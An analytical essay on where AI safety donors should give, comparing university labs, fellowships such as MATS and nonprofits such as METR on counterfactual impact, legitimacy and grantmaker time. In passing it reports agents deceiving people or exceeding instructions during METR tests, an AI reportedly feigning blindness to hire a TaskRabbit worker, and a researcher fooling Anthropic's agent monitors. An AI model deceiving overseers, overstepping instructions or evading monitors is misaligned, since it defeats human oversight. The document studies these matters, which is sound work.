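Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that the camp turned 5 to 10 percent of its participants into safety researchers who had not already been heading that way. The figure falls to 1.6 percent if everyone who didn't answer the survey is counted as unaffected. MATS may do better or worse, but the gap between 5 percent and the 75 percent of MATS alumni who work in the field shows that counting alumni is a poor way to measure a program's effect. At $60,000 a place, MATS would cost $80,000 per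 alumnus in the field, but $1.2 million per additional researcher if only 5 percent entered the field because of the program.

In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni by MATS, 32 respondents credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add more to what the field can do than a better résumé or reference does, unless the résumé or reference helps an employer find someone it would have overlooked. The survey drew mostly engaged alumni, and its employer data look unreliable because they show 94 percent of the latest cohort working at safety organizations and 100 percent at frontier companies.

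The extended model suggests that a short program can be worthwhile even if it causes only a small share of a fellow's later work. Suppose a fellow starts work a year from now and has the same ten-year career as the PhD graduate. Because that career starts four years earlier, it is worth 239 QARYs instead of 98. MATS would match the scientist grant if it were responsible for only 4 percent of that career. If the fellow counts as only 0.1 of a scientist, as a PhD student does in the model, the career is worth 36 QARYs and MATS would have to be responsible for 28 percent of it. Arb's estimate for the camp falls between these two percentages.

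A three-month fellowship can't replace a five-year PhD for someone who doesn't yet know how to do research. A program that accepts about one applicant in 20 can choose people who have already learned a lot elsewhere, often at a university's expense. It also uses nearly one mentor per fellow, and those mentors could spend the time on other work in the field, whoever pays them. Some MATS alumni have gone back to universities, joining research groups at Berkeley and New York University. A donor would probably do better to treat the two as successive stages than as rivals, using a fellowship to test someone's interest before anybody pays for a PhD.

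### Graduates who join frontier companies

A third of CHAI's listed graduates work for AI developers. Whether this is a gain depends first on the job. Graduates on a company's safety team can study unreleased models and may influence what the company does with them, while those who make models more capable could add to the risk the donor was trying to reduce.

Few fellowship alumni seem to take AI jobs outside safety. Clay estimated that about 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found three people working on capabilities, one of them on Anthropic's pretraining team. People in such jobs may be less likely to answer a safety program's survey, so the true number could be higher.

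Even when a student takes a safety job, the value of the training depends on who would otherwise have filled it. If the company would have hired someone almost as good, the training added only the difference between the two candidates. If no suitable candidate was available, or the company would have hired one away from METR, the field has gained nearly a whole researcher. Participants at the meeting where the 59 leaders gave their forecasts broadly agreed that the field was short of people, not money. That supports the higher estimate for experienced researchers, but the large number of applicants to MATS suggests that beginners are easier to replace.

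Companies that can offer several times a professor's salary could also afford to train their own staff, so it is unclear whether donors should pay for the training. One of the leaders thought that most safety fellowships act as internship programs for the companies. A donor may still find that acceptable if the company would otherwise have trained the same person for a different job. But the grant is a poor use of money if the student already planned to join a safety team and needed only a degree to get in.

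A donor who gives no credit for company jobs still loses less than one would expect from CHAI's numbers. In the strict count, removing the two people on company safety teams lowers the total from 15 scientists to 13. If each of the other three people at AI developers did as much harm as one scientist does good, the total would fall to 10, though there is no evidence that they do. It would stay that high because the professor counts for more than everyone else.

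### Training at nonprofits

Nonprofits also train people, and not only through fellowships. A new employee at METR learns from experienced colleagues and may later take those skills elsewhere. By Krueger's figures for industry, a senior researcher might train about three people in five years. The scientist baseline omits this benefit as well.

Some of the best outcomes from short programs are new organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told MATS that it "almost certainly would not have happened" without the fellowship. This is a founder's own judgment in an advertisement for the program, but it is about what the program caused, which can't be learned from the alumni counts. As with CHAI's professors, a few exceptional people could account for most of the value.

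Nonprofits offer training separately, so a donor can fund it without funding a university. The cost of supporting an MIT student for five years could instead cover METR's cheapest new researcher for a year and one and a half places at MATS.

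## Legitimacy and independence

The last term in the formula for value per dollar is legitimacy, meaning trust in research based on who did it and how others checked it. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) measured a related attitude that they call the cultural authority of science. It combines trust in science as a way of producing reliable knowledge, acceptance of scientists' role in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society. The first two matter most to a safety donor, because a finding that officials don't believe or never hear about is unlikely to change a law.

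Even sound research lacks legitimacy if outsiders have no reason to trust it, as was the case while MIRI kept logical induction confidential. Fame doesn't make research trustworthy either. According to one widely cited story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test that blocks bots, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. Legitimacy also differs from independence from AI companies, since an eminent professor may be on a company's payroll and an unknown researcher may have no obligations to anyone.

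The case for counting legitimacy as a benefit of a university grant assumes that people trust university research more than nonprofit research, that their trust changes what scientists and officials do, and that the grant adds some trust that would otherwise be missing.

### Whom the public trusts

The first premise is true when universities are compared with companies, but much less clearly so when they are compared with nonprofits. Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science* describes a survey of 5,281 UK adults in 2025. Ipsos' *Views on scientists and researchers* reports that 87 percent of these adults trusted university scientists to follow the rules of their profession, 84 percent trusted scientists at charities, and 48 percent trusted those at private companies other than drug makers. By this measure, charities have more than nine-tenths of universities' advantage over companies. But respondents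 were probably thinking of medical charities rather than a small, unfamiliar research group in Berkeley.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. University AI researchers ranked first, followed by international bodies and AI researchers at nonprofits. One in five respondents trusted nobody. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reported the same poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It combined the three sources into a single figure of 69 percent, which does not show the gap between universities and nonprofits.

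People also seem to consider who would benefit from the advice. In the Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), 80 percent of UK respondents considered research charities trustworthy on how much the government should spend on research, compared with 72 percent for universities, which would receive much of that money. A safety nonprofit could face the same suspicion when it warns that AI is dangerous, because its donations depend on people believing that.

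In the United States, trust in universities also varies by party. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, found that 71 percent of Democrats but only 46 percent of Republicans thought universities contributed at least quite a bit to American science. More Republicans, 56 percent, thought this of private companies. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), slightly more Americans distrusted than trusted schools and universities to use AI responsibly, although AI companies did worse. A university's name may therefore help a donor with only some officials.

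### What officials and scientists do with that trust

There is less evidence for the second premise. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people, found that in most countries most people trust scientists and want them more involved in policymaking. The survey does not show whether officials act on that wish.

Some American legislators have said they care how researchers check their work. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, whose new AI Safety Institute was about to fund outside research. According to the Office of Rep. Foushee (2023), they complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and hadn't benefited from revision after expert criticism. They asked NIST to promote scientific quality among its research partners. A nonprofit that submits its work to outside experts could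 meet that standard as well as a university. NIST didn't exclude nonprofits, and METR lists itself as a member of the institute's consortium.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), shows whom governments call on for a scientific assessment. Of its 24 senior advisers, 17 list a university as their affiliation. Of the 24 members of the writing group, 11 list a university and about ten list a nonprofit or think tank, including Apollo Research and Epoch AI. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, lists both a university and LawZero. A university affiliation seems to matter more for the senior advisers than for the writers. But the advisers include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whom governments might well have invited wherever he worked.

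### How the subject became respectable

The third premise, about what one more grant adds, was probably strongest when few mainstream scientists took the subject seriously. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. The article credits a few established academics, including CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, with bringing alignment to mainstream researchers. Open Philanthropy's early grants to CHAI may therefore have made the field considerably more respectable.

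In May 2023, many of the best-known scientists in AI signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) recounts. Experts still disagree enormously about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

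O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024, 77 percent of them at universities or research organizations. When asked what worried them most, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often. Respondents could name only one main worry, so many more may have taken existential risk or alignment and control seriously. Fewer than one in twelve of those invited replied.

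Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and most safety papers at the leading conferences have no visible link to a safety funder. Another grant to a large department therefore does less to make safety research respectable than CHAI's first grant did. It could still help with a topic that academics avoid, or in a country where no prominent professor works on safety.

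### A closed community

Critics think the nonprofits have created their own legitimacy problem. Transformer describes a community whose members share funders, offices, friends and sometimes homes. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organizations close to it. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, used to work at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards center, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These ties don't show that anyone acted improperly, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled them in good faith. But when several of these organizations give an official the same warning, their opinions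 may not be independent.

Shared funding can also concentrate research on a few topics. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it partly to grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to the topic rediscovered existing methods because they didn't engage with mainstream conferences. In 2023, Krueger reported that one reason safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at those conferences was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

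Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming (covertly pursuing goals that developers didn't intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and observers were thrilled when she signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers had raised her like a child and recorded what impressed them, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast but documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published the result.

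In their comparison, Summerfield and colleagues identify similar weaknesses in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and language that attributes human intentions to models. For example, one study of models that cheated at chess counted unexpected moves as hacks, though these could have been bad moves. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main papers they discussed had passed peer review. A small group of overlapping authors had written most of them, which increased the risk of groupthink.

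This is a good argument for better experiments, but a weaker one for universities. Terrace had a university post the whole time he went from hoping that Nim would talk to showing that it couldn't. Careful records exposed the mistake, and a nonprofit can keep those too. Some of the criticized work came from Anthropic, so moving money from nonprofits to professors would not have prevented it.

Nonprofits have also begun to use better evidence. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehavior and relied instead on real incidents and on cheating during its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

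### What peer review costs

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". METR's Frontier Risk Report covered February and March 2026 and came out on May 19. A three-month review would have delayed it until August, when companies might already have replaced the models it described.

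The delay matters less for research that doesn't concern a particular model. At the 20 percent discount rate used earlier, a three-month wait reduces the value of research by about 5 percent. Researchers can avoid even that by posting the paper online before submitting it, as people throughout machine learning do. They then lose only the time it takes to write a proper paper and answer the reviewers.

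Conference reviewers may not add much. Reviewing is difficult, compulsory and unpaid, and some academics hand it to ChatGPT. The conference ICML has condemned the practice and forbidden authors from hiding instructions in their papers for a chatbot to give a favorable review. Acceptance by such a conference is a rather weak guarantee of quality, though it exposes the work to people outside the safety community. A donor who wants closer scrutiny can commission it, as Open Philanthropy did for MIRI in 2016.

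### Standing without a university

METR and Apollo Research have become authorities without a university's name. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also works with the UK AI Security Institute and assists the European AI Office. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists METR and Apollo Research among the outside groups that have tested companies' models before release. Both organizations earned their standing through useful, narrow work that few professors could do, and a new nonprofit wouldn't automatically have the same standing.

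However, access creates a conflict of interest because METR needs the companies' permission to continue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and objected to only some of the redactions they wanted. The Future of Life Institute describes a similar arrangement, in which evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed the text and possibly redacted parts of it.

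METR does publish findings that companies might not like. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. METR also reported that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes. A professor who tested the same software would face much the same pressure, because tenure protects a professor's job but doesn't guarantee access to the next model.

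### Three hard cases

If legitimacy came simply from working at a university, these cases would be easy to rank:

| | University name | Outside review | Independent of AI companies | Independent of safety donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor with a single safety donor | Yes | Usually | Yes | Partly |
| Nonprofit that publishes in peer-reviewed venues | No | Yes | Yes, unless it needs their models | No |
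| University lab paid by an AI company | Yes | Usually | No | Yes |

A professor whose lab has a single donor can disagree with that donor and still be paid by the university. The lab's students and postdocs have less protection. Saphra and a co-author joked in 2024 that academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability partly because "funders need grant recipients". An official who distrusts the safety community because its members share a funder has little reason to make an exception for this lab. The university's name adds the most legitimacy if colleagues with no stake in safety examine the work, for example on thesis committees.

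A nonprofit that publishes in peer-reviewed venues directly addresses the House members' complaint. It lacks only a university's name, which made a difference of three percentage points in the British survey. For a donor who cares about influencing policy, it may well be more legitimate than a professor who posts papers online and never submits them for peer review.

Ipsos asked people about a scientist's employer, so it is unclear whether a university lab funded by a company would get the 87 percent trust given to universities or the 48 percent given to companies. Americans don't seem to object to company funding itself. Eom and colleagues found that 52 percent supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 46.5 percent for federal funding. But people who support industry funding may still doubt the results.

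The conflict of interest also depends on the project. A company has an obvious interest in the results of a test of its own model, but little reason to influence work on a theorem. A donor should ask who chose the topic, whether the company can delay publication and how much of the lab's work could continue without the company's money. When OpenAI added money to the Alignment Project, it paid for proposals that reviewers had already vetted, which gave it less opportunity to influence the research than a contract with a single lab would.

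### How much could legitimacy be worth?

Nobody seems to have put a dollar value on legitimacy. To do so, a donor would have to know how much a university's name raises the chance of a good decision, and what that decision is worth. Suppose a new testing requirement would be worth $20 million to the donor. If the name raises the chance of adoption by one percentage point, legitimacy is worth $200,000, but if it raises the chance by a tenth of a point, legitimacy is worth $20,000. Surveys can't show which estimate is right, because they measure what people think of institutions, not what officials do after reading a report. An experiment could test this by giving officials the same report under different letterheads, but none seems to exist for AI safety.

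A funder can still set an upper limit on the value of a university lab's legitimacy by working out what similar trust would cost elsewhere. Suppose a METR researcher spends a month turning a report into a paper and answering reviewers, which costs about $33,000 at METR's lowest price. A professor then spends a month checking the work and publishes a signed review, for about $27,000 at the MIT rates used earlier. If readers trust the result as much as a university lab's paper, the funder shouldn't value the lab's legitimacy at more than $60,000 per paper.

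The funder can then compare this limit with the amount needed to change the decision. In the earlier example of a grant that mostly replaced other money, $1.2 million produced a gain of 1.2 units at the university lab and 2.0 units at the nonprofit. At the nonprofit's cost of $600,000 per unit, legitimacy would have to be worth $480,000 to close the gap. If the nonprofit's three researcher-years produced three papers, the package would cost about $180,000, so legitimacy could close at most three-eighths of the gap.

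That limit is probably too low if the donor mainly wants other professors to take up a neglected topic, since a signed review won't persuade a department to teach a course or hire someone. It may be too high if the audience is a Republican official who thinks little of universities, because the university's name could then be worth nothing. The donor might do better to spend the $60,000 on the review alone in that case.

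## What major donors have said and done

No major donor seems to have published a comparison of university labs with independent nonprofits. Major donors' grants and statements are still useful to a smaller donor, because the largest funders hear from hundreds of applicants and can see what earlier grants achieved. But the largest, Coefficient Giving, has more money than its staff can give away, while a smaller donor is usually limited by money rather than staff time. This difference affects what Coefficient Giving funds.

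### How much they give

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Staff working on AI safety | 2026 dollars per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million (estimate) | about $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | $350 million (estimate) | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million (estimate) | 2 | $125 million |
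| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | 8 | $4 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | about $10 million | $20 million (estimate) | 2 | $10 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | no recent report | $3 million (estimate) | 1 | $3 million |

These totals include policy work, training and community building as well as research. Some of the estimates are rough. The figure for Longview is double what it directed in the first half of the year, and the figure for the OpenAI Foundation is extrapolated from the $130 million in grants it has announced.

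Coefficient Giving reports slightly different figures. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it said it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing more people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

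Only part of this money pays for technical research. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, some of it for building up the field, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. For 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted only $28 million in technical safety grants, based mostly on titles in the public database. That is a sixth of what Coefficient Giving reports for the year under its broader heading. So if $1 billion is going into AI safety, research groups won't necessarily receive most of it.

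### Asking for proposals

Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on its 2025 request for technical proposals. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy wrote in the request that many researchers had switched to safety in recent years and produced impactful work, and that much work remained. This is an argument for funding people who aren't yet in the field, many of whom work at universities.

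The start-up packages for new professors fit this reasoning. People still looking for a faculty job could apply, even if they thought they might go into industry.

Open Philanthropy's request allowed new nonprofits to apply, but Open Philanthropy warned that they would face a higher bar and more due diligence than other applicants. It didn't elaborate on the higher bar. One likely reason is that a new professor joins a university that already has accountants, buildings and a hiring process, while the founder of a nonprofit has to set these up.

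Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and was especially eager to fund some of them, such as testing whether models pretend to be aligned during training. It set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of advanced AI and for new approaches to aligning superintelligence, so an organization like the MIRI of 2016 would have found it hard to win a grant. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew, so an unfamiliar topic might have been at a disadvantage whether it came from a university or a nonprofit.

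Universities had also benefited from earlier funding. Open Philanthropy lists professors who received grants through a previous request, including Chelsea Finn at Stanford, Dan Klein at Berkeley and He He at New York University. The PhD fellowships and the grants to CHAI also helped fund the training of researchers.

Open Philanthropy was similarly cautious about new organizations in a separate request for proposals on AI governance. It generally preferred projects at established institutions, such as think tanks and academic labs, or in close collaboration with them. It discouraged proposals for new organizations with several broad objectives because it thought they should start with one focused mission and expand later.

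### Looking for founders

Coefficient Giving closed the governance request on January 25, 2026, so that its staff could spend more time identifying and filling important gaps. This change of strategy took staff time away from evaluating applications in general, but it didn't cut short the technical request, which offered start-up packages to professors and had already closed to most applicants in April 2025, as planned.

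Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, divides Coefficient Giving's AI grants into three groups: proposals that people send in, renewals for existing grantees, and new organizations that the staff help create. To create one, the staff identify a gap, recruit a founder and help the project start quickly. They have moved toward this approach because they now expect advanced AI sooner and many gaps had attracted no good applications. Muehlhauser's examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialized outside auditors.

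Later in 2026 Coefficient Giving made a public call for founders, *Project Tailwind*. It offers a bounty for referring a successful founder and employs talent scouts to look for more. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which all have institutions such as accident investigators and independent auditors. Many of these would be hard to run as a professor's research group, so the preference for new organizations partly reflects the kind of work Coefficient Giving now wants. That preference isn't strong evidence that a nonprofit would do better than a university on a research problem that suits both.

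Coefficient Giving's main reasons for spending more and deciding faster are that it thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years and that it expects a wave of new donors. Organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use a lot of money well, so Coefficient Giving wants them to start growing now. It values a dollar received today more than a dollar in two years, which is consistent with the research discount rate used earlier.

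Both reasons favor groups that can grow quickly. A nonprofit can hire 30 researchers if it finds them, which is more than the number of students a professor can supervise. Coefficient Giving also encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. This may help them hire people away from frontier companies, but it also raises the cost per researcher-year. Other donors may then have to match those salaries at the nonprofits they support.

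One of the new projects does involve academics. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with him. So a famous professor can still get money quickly, at least for a project more ambitious than adding a few students to a lab.

### Who receives the money

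Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to publish its totals by type of recipient, but a list of 25 AI grants on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025 gives a partial picture. The table classifies these grants by the organization that received the money. Its last column includes only grants whose titles suggest technical safety research or tests of AI models.

| Recipient | All 25 grants | Technical research and testing |
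|---|---|---|
| Universities | $13.0 million (7 grants) | $3.9 million (4 grants) |
| Nonprofits and think tanks | $15.8 million (16 grants) | $2.4 million (6 grants) |
| Other | $0.7 million (2 grants) | $0.7 million (1 grant) |

Universities received 44 percent of the money and more than half of the money for technical work. Their two largest grants were $5.4 million for AI governance at Oxford and $3.6 million for research on AI trends at MIT, neither of which went to the kind of lab this comparison covers. One of the nonprofit grants was $59,400 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for a lab at UC Berkeley, so counting by recipient slightly understates what universities got.

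This sample is so small that a single grant can substantially change the result. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI, nearly as much as the 25 grants combined. Adding it to the list halves the universities' share to 22 percent. Also adding a $2,587,634 computing grant for safety research at UC Berkeley, from a later Open Philanthropy list, raises the share to 26 percent.

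The largest grants that Coefficient Giving has announced in 2026 lean much further toward independent organizations:

| Recipient | Amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new organization for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving | $160 million | Four times the planned budget of the whole 2025 technical request |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million for two years | About 12 times its 2024 spending, per year |
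| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | More than double the previous four years of support |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to start | About six times Aaronson's grant |

These grants total at least $308 million, almost a third of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. None of the money goes to an established university lab. But an announcement naturally features the biggest grants, and few professors could spend $70 million. Coefficient Giving may also be making dozens of grants to professors that are too small to mention.

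The Redwood grant also illustrates the difference between average and marginal value. Redwood pioneered research on AI control with a budget of about $3 million a year, and it will now have about $35 million. At the bottom of METR's pay range, that would pay for 89 researchers, or 57 if each also used $16,000 of computing a month. Redwood's record is a good reason to trust its judgment, but it is weak evidence of how useful a fiftieth researcher would be.

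For most individual grants, the published text states the purpose but doesn't justify the grant. The text for FAR.AI's grant, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, lists a larger research team, a fellowship program and a governance team. The text for Aaronson's grant, in Longterm Wiki's *Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory*, names the professor and the subject. Both grants fall within the funder's focus area, but neither text explains why the funder chose that recipient or what it turned down to pay for the grant.

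### What other donors prefer

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is the clearest example of a donor that prefers universities. It mainly funds academic research, and in 2025 it made 27 AI safety grants averaging about $370,000. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists projects such as defenses against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads) and ways to measure the harm agents do. These are close to mainstream computer science, so some of the professors might have found funding elsewhere.

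Schmidt Sciences doesn't seem to have argued that universities are better value than nonprofits. It may prefer universities because it is a science foundation, and most of its other AI grants have nothing to do with safety. A Schmidt grant is worth somewhat more to a small lab than its dollar amount, because grantees can apply to use the Center for AI Safety's free computing cluster.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, typically $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. It gave David Krueger $200,000 for computing when he was starting his group at Cambridge, according to ARM Fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*. New professors often can't cover that sort of expense. The fund's former grantmakers say they are proud to have supported people early in their careers who went on to do significant work, which is an argument for picking people early, wherever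 they work.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn has published detailed priorities for what the work should achieve, such as liability laws, speed limits on AI development and ways to switch AI systems off, but they don't specify who should do it. The fund made 89 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000 each.

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, and it doesn't seem to have explained publicly how it weighs universities against nonprofits. The OpenAI Foundation hasn't either. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its "AI resilience" program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people as well as the safety of models. A group that wants to be independent of AI companies would have to consider how officials might view a grant from the foundation, since its wealth depends on OpenAI.

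The company OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, saying that no single organization could make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support conceptual approaches people could pursue outside frontier companies. Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic also back the project, which has raised £27 million in total, according to UK AISI. These donors share one selection process, so they don't each need staff to read the same applications.

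### What a grantmaker's time costs

Somebody has to investigate a grant before a donor can make it. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have moved usually goes unspent for another year. The main drawback of spending a grantmaker's time on one grant is therefore that it delays the others that person could have worked on.

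A grantmaker who moves $30 million in 45 working weeks moves about $667,000 a week. At the 20 percent discount rate used earlier, delaying that amount by a year wastes about $133,000. A week spent on one application therefore costs Coefficient Giving about $133,000, on top of the grantmaker's salary.

The table applies this to three imaginary grants. The lab grant is the "targeted" one from the first example, and the renewal has the same value per dollar as the nonprofit grant in that example. The figures for the new organization and all the investigation times are invented.

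| | Targeted lab grant | Large nonprofit renewal | New organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | $600,000 | $20 million | $10 million |
| Value per $1 million, ignoring staff time | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Grantmaker's time | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Cost of that time | $0.4 million | $0.5 million | $2.7 million |
| **Value per $1 million, including staff time** | **2.10** | **2.44** | **2.37** |

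Counting staff time reverses the ranking. The lab grant falls from first to last because three weeks of work add two-thirds to its cost, while four weeks add less than 3 percent to the renewal's. The new organization has to be about a quarter more valuable per dollar than the renewal to justify the search for a founder. Muehlhauser says creating an organization takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two kinds of grant. Coefficient Giving must therefore believe that the gaps it is filling are worth considerably more than another renewal.

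At a discount rate of 10 percent a year instead of 20, the lab grant and the new organization are almost level, and both are ahead of the renewal. If a grantmaker could give $100 million a year, the lab grant would fall to 1.1 and the new organization to 1.6, while the renewal would barely change.

The time a funder spends investigating also matters. If a grantmaker could decide on the lab grant in half a week, its value would be 3.15 per million, well ahead of the others. A request for proposals makes quick decisions easier because staff read many similar applications together and can reject most of them after 300 words. For small grants, Open Philanthropy expected a written proposal and a short video call to be enough. Closing a request therefore hurts applicants for small academic grants more than large nonprofits, which can get their renewals without one.

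In its governance request, Coefficient Giving counted evaluators' time as one of the costs of a project, and it wanted other funders to support projects under $200,000 a year. A year's funding for one MIT student would, on its own, have fallen below that threshold.

Most of this doesn't apply to a donor with $600,000 to give. Three weeks spent investigating the lab grant wouldn't delay $2 million in other grants, so the lab grant keeps its original value of 3.5 and ranks first. Small donors who are willing to investigate grants themselves, or who already know the professor, have an advantage with the grants that Coefficient Giving finds too time-consuming to evaluate. Its preference for large grants is a poor guide for them.

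Some readers doubted Muehlhauser's claim, made while he was trying to recruit people, that there is a shortage of grantmakers. One estimated that there were about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker, which didn't seem like too many to handle. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out people who would enter the field if someone funded them. Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't just investigate less thoroughly. It has been doing so, and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator.

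A lack of good proposals has also been a problem. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a staff shortage had held the program back for a year or two. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If that is still true, hiring more people to read applications won't help much, and staff time is better spent creating projects. A professor with a well-prepared safety project would also be more valuable to a donor than the size of the grant suggests.

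### Why strong nonprofits still have funding gaps

If Coefficient Giving has more money than it can spend, one would expect it to have fully funded the nonprofits it likes. A reader called Scott, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), named five that could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo Research, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF hires people like him for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. Scott argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or it is harder than it looks and SFF should stop.

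Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good one might still need money. Each has a different implication for another donor:

| Reason for the gap | What another donor's money does |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving | Makes it more independent, though it may not add much research |
| Coefficient Giving thinks the extra work is useful but below its standard | Pays for work that probably wouldn't happen otherwise |
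| The nonprofit found a use for more money soon after its last grant | Lets it start the extra work before its next renewal |
| Coefficient Giving hasn't had time to investigate | Lets the work start sooner, and may replace a later grant |

The donor's money makes the most difference in the second row, because nobody else is likely to pay, but a well-informed funder has decided that its own next dollar is better spent elsewhere. A donor with good reason to disagree should still fund the work. One who was relying on Coefficient Giving's past support as a sign of quality should be more careful, because that support was for earlier work and Coefficient Giving may have turned down the new work.

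Muehlhauser also mentioned that a gap may no longer exist, because Coefficient Giving has approved a large grant that outsiders haven't heard about yet. In some cases, it knows something unfavorable about a nonprofit that it can't share. Another reader suggested that Coefficient Giving could tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applied to each applicant. Without that information, a donor can ask the nonprofit when it last applied to Coefficient Giving, how much it asked for and what it heard back.

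The last row matters most for judging what would have happened anyway. If a donor gives a nonprofit $1 million that Coefficient Giving would have provided six months later, the earlier start adds about a tenth to the value of the work, at a 20 percent discount rate. The rest of the benefit depends on what Coefficient Giving does with the $1 million it saves. While it is short of staff, it may leave that money unspent for another year, so a grant that replaces its money currently achieves less than it would if money were scarce.
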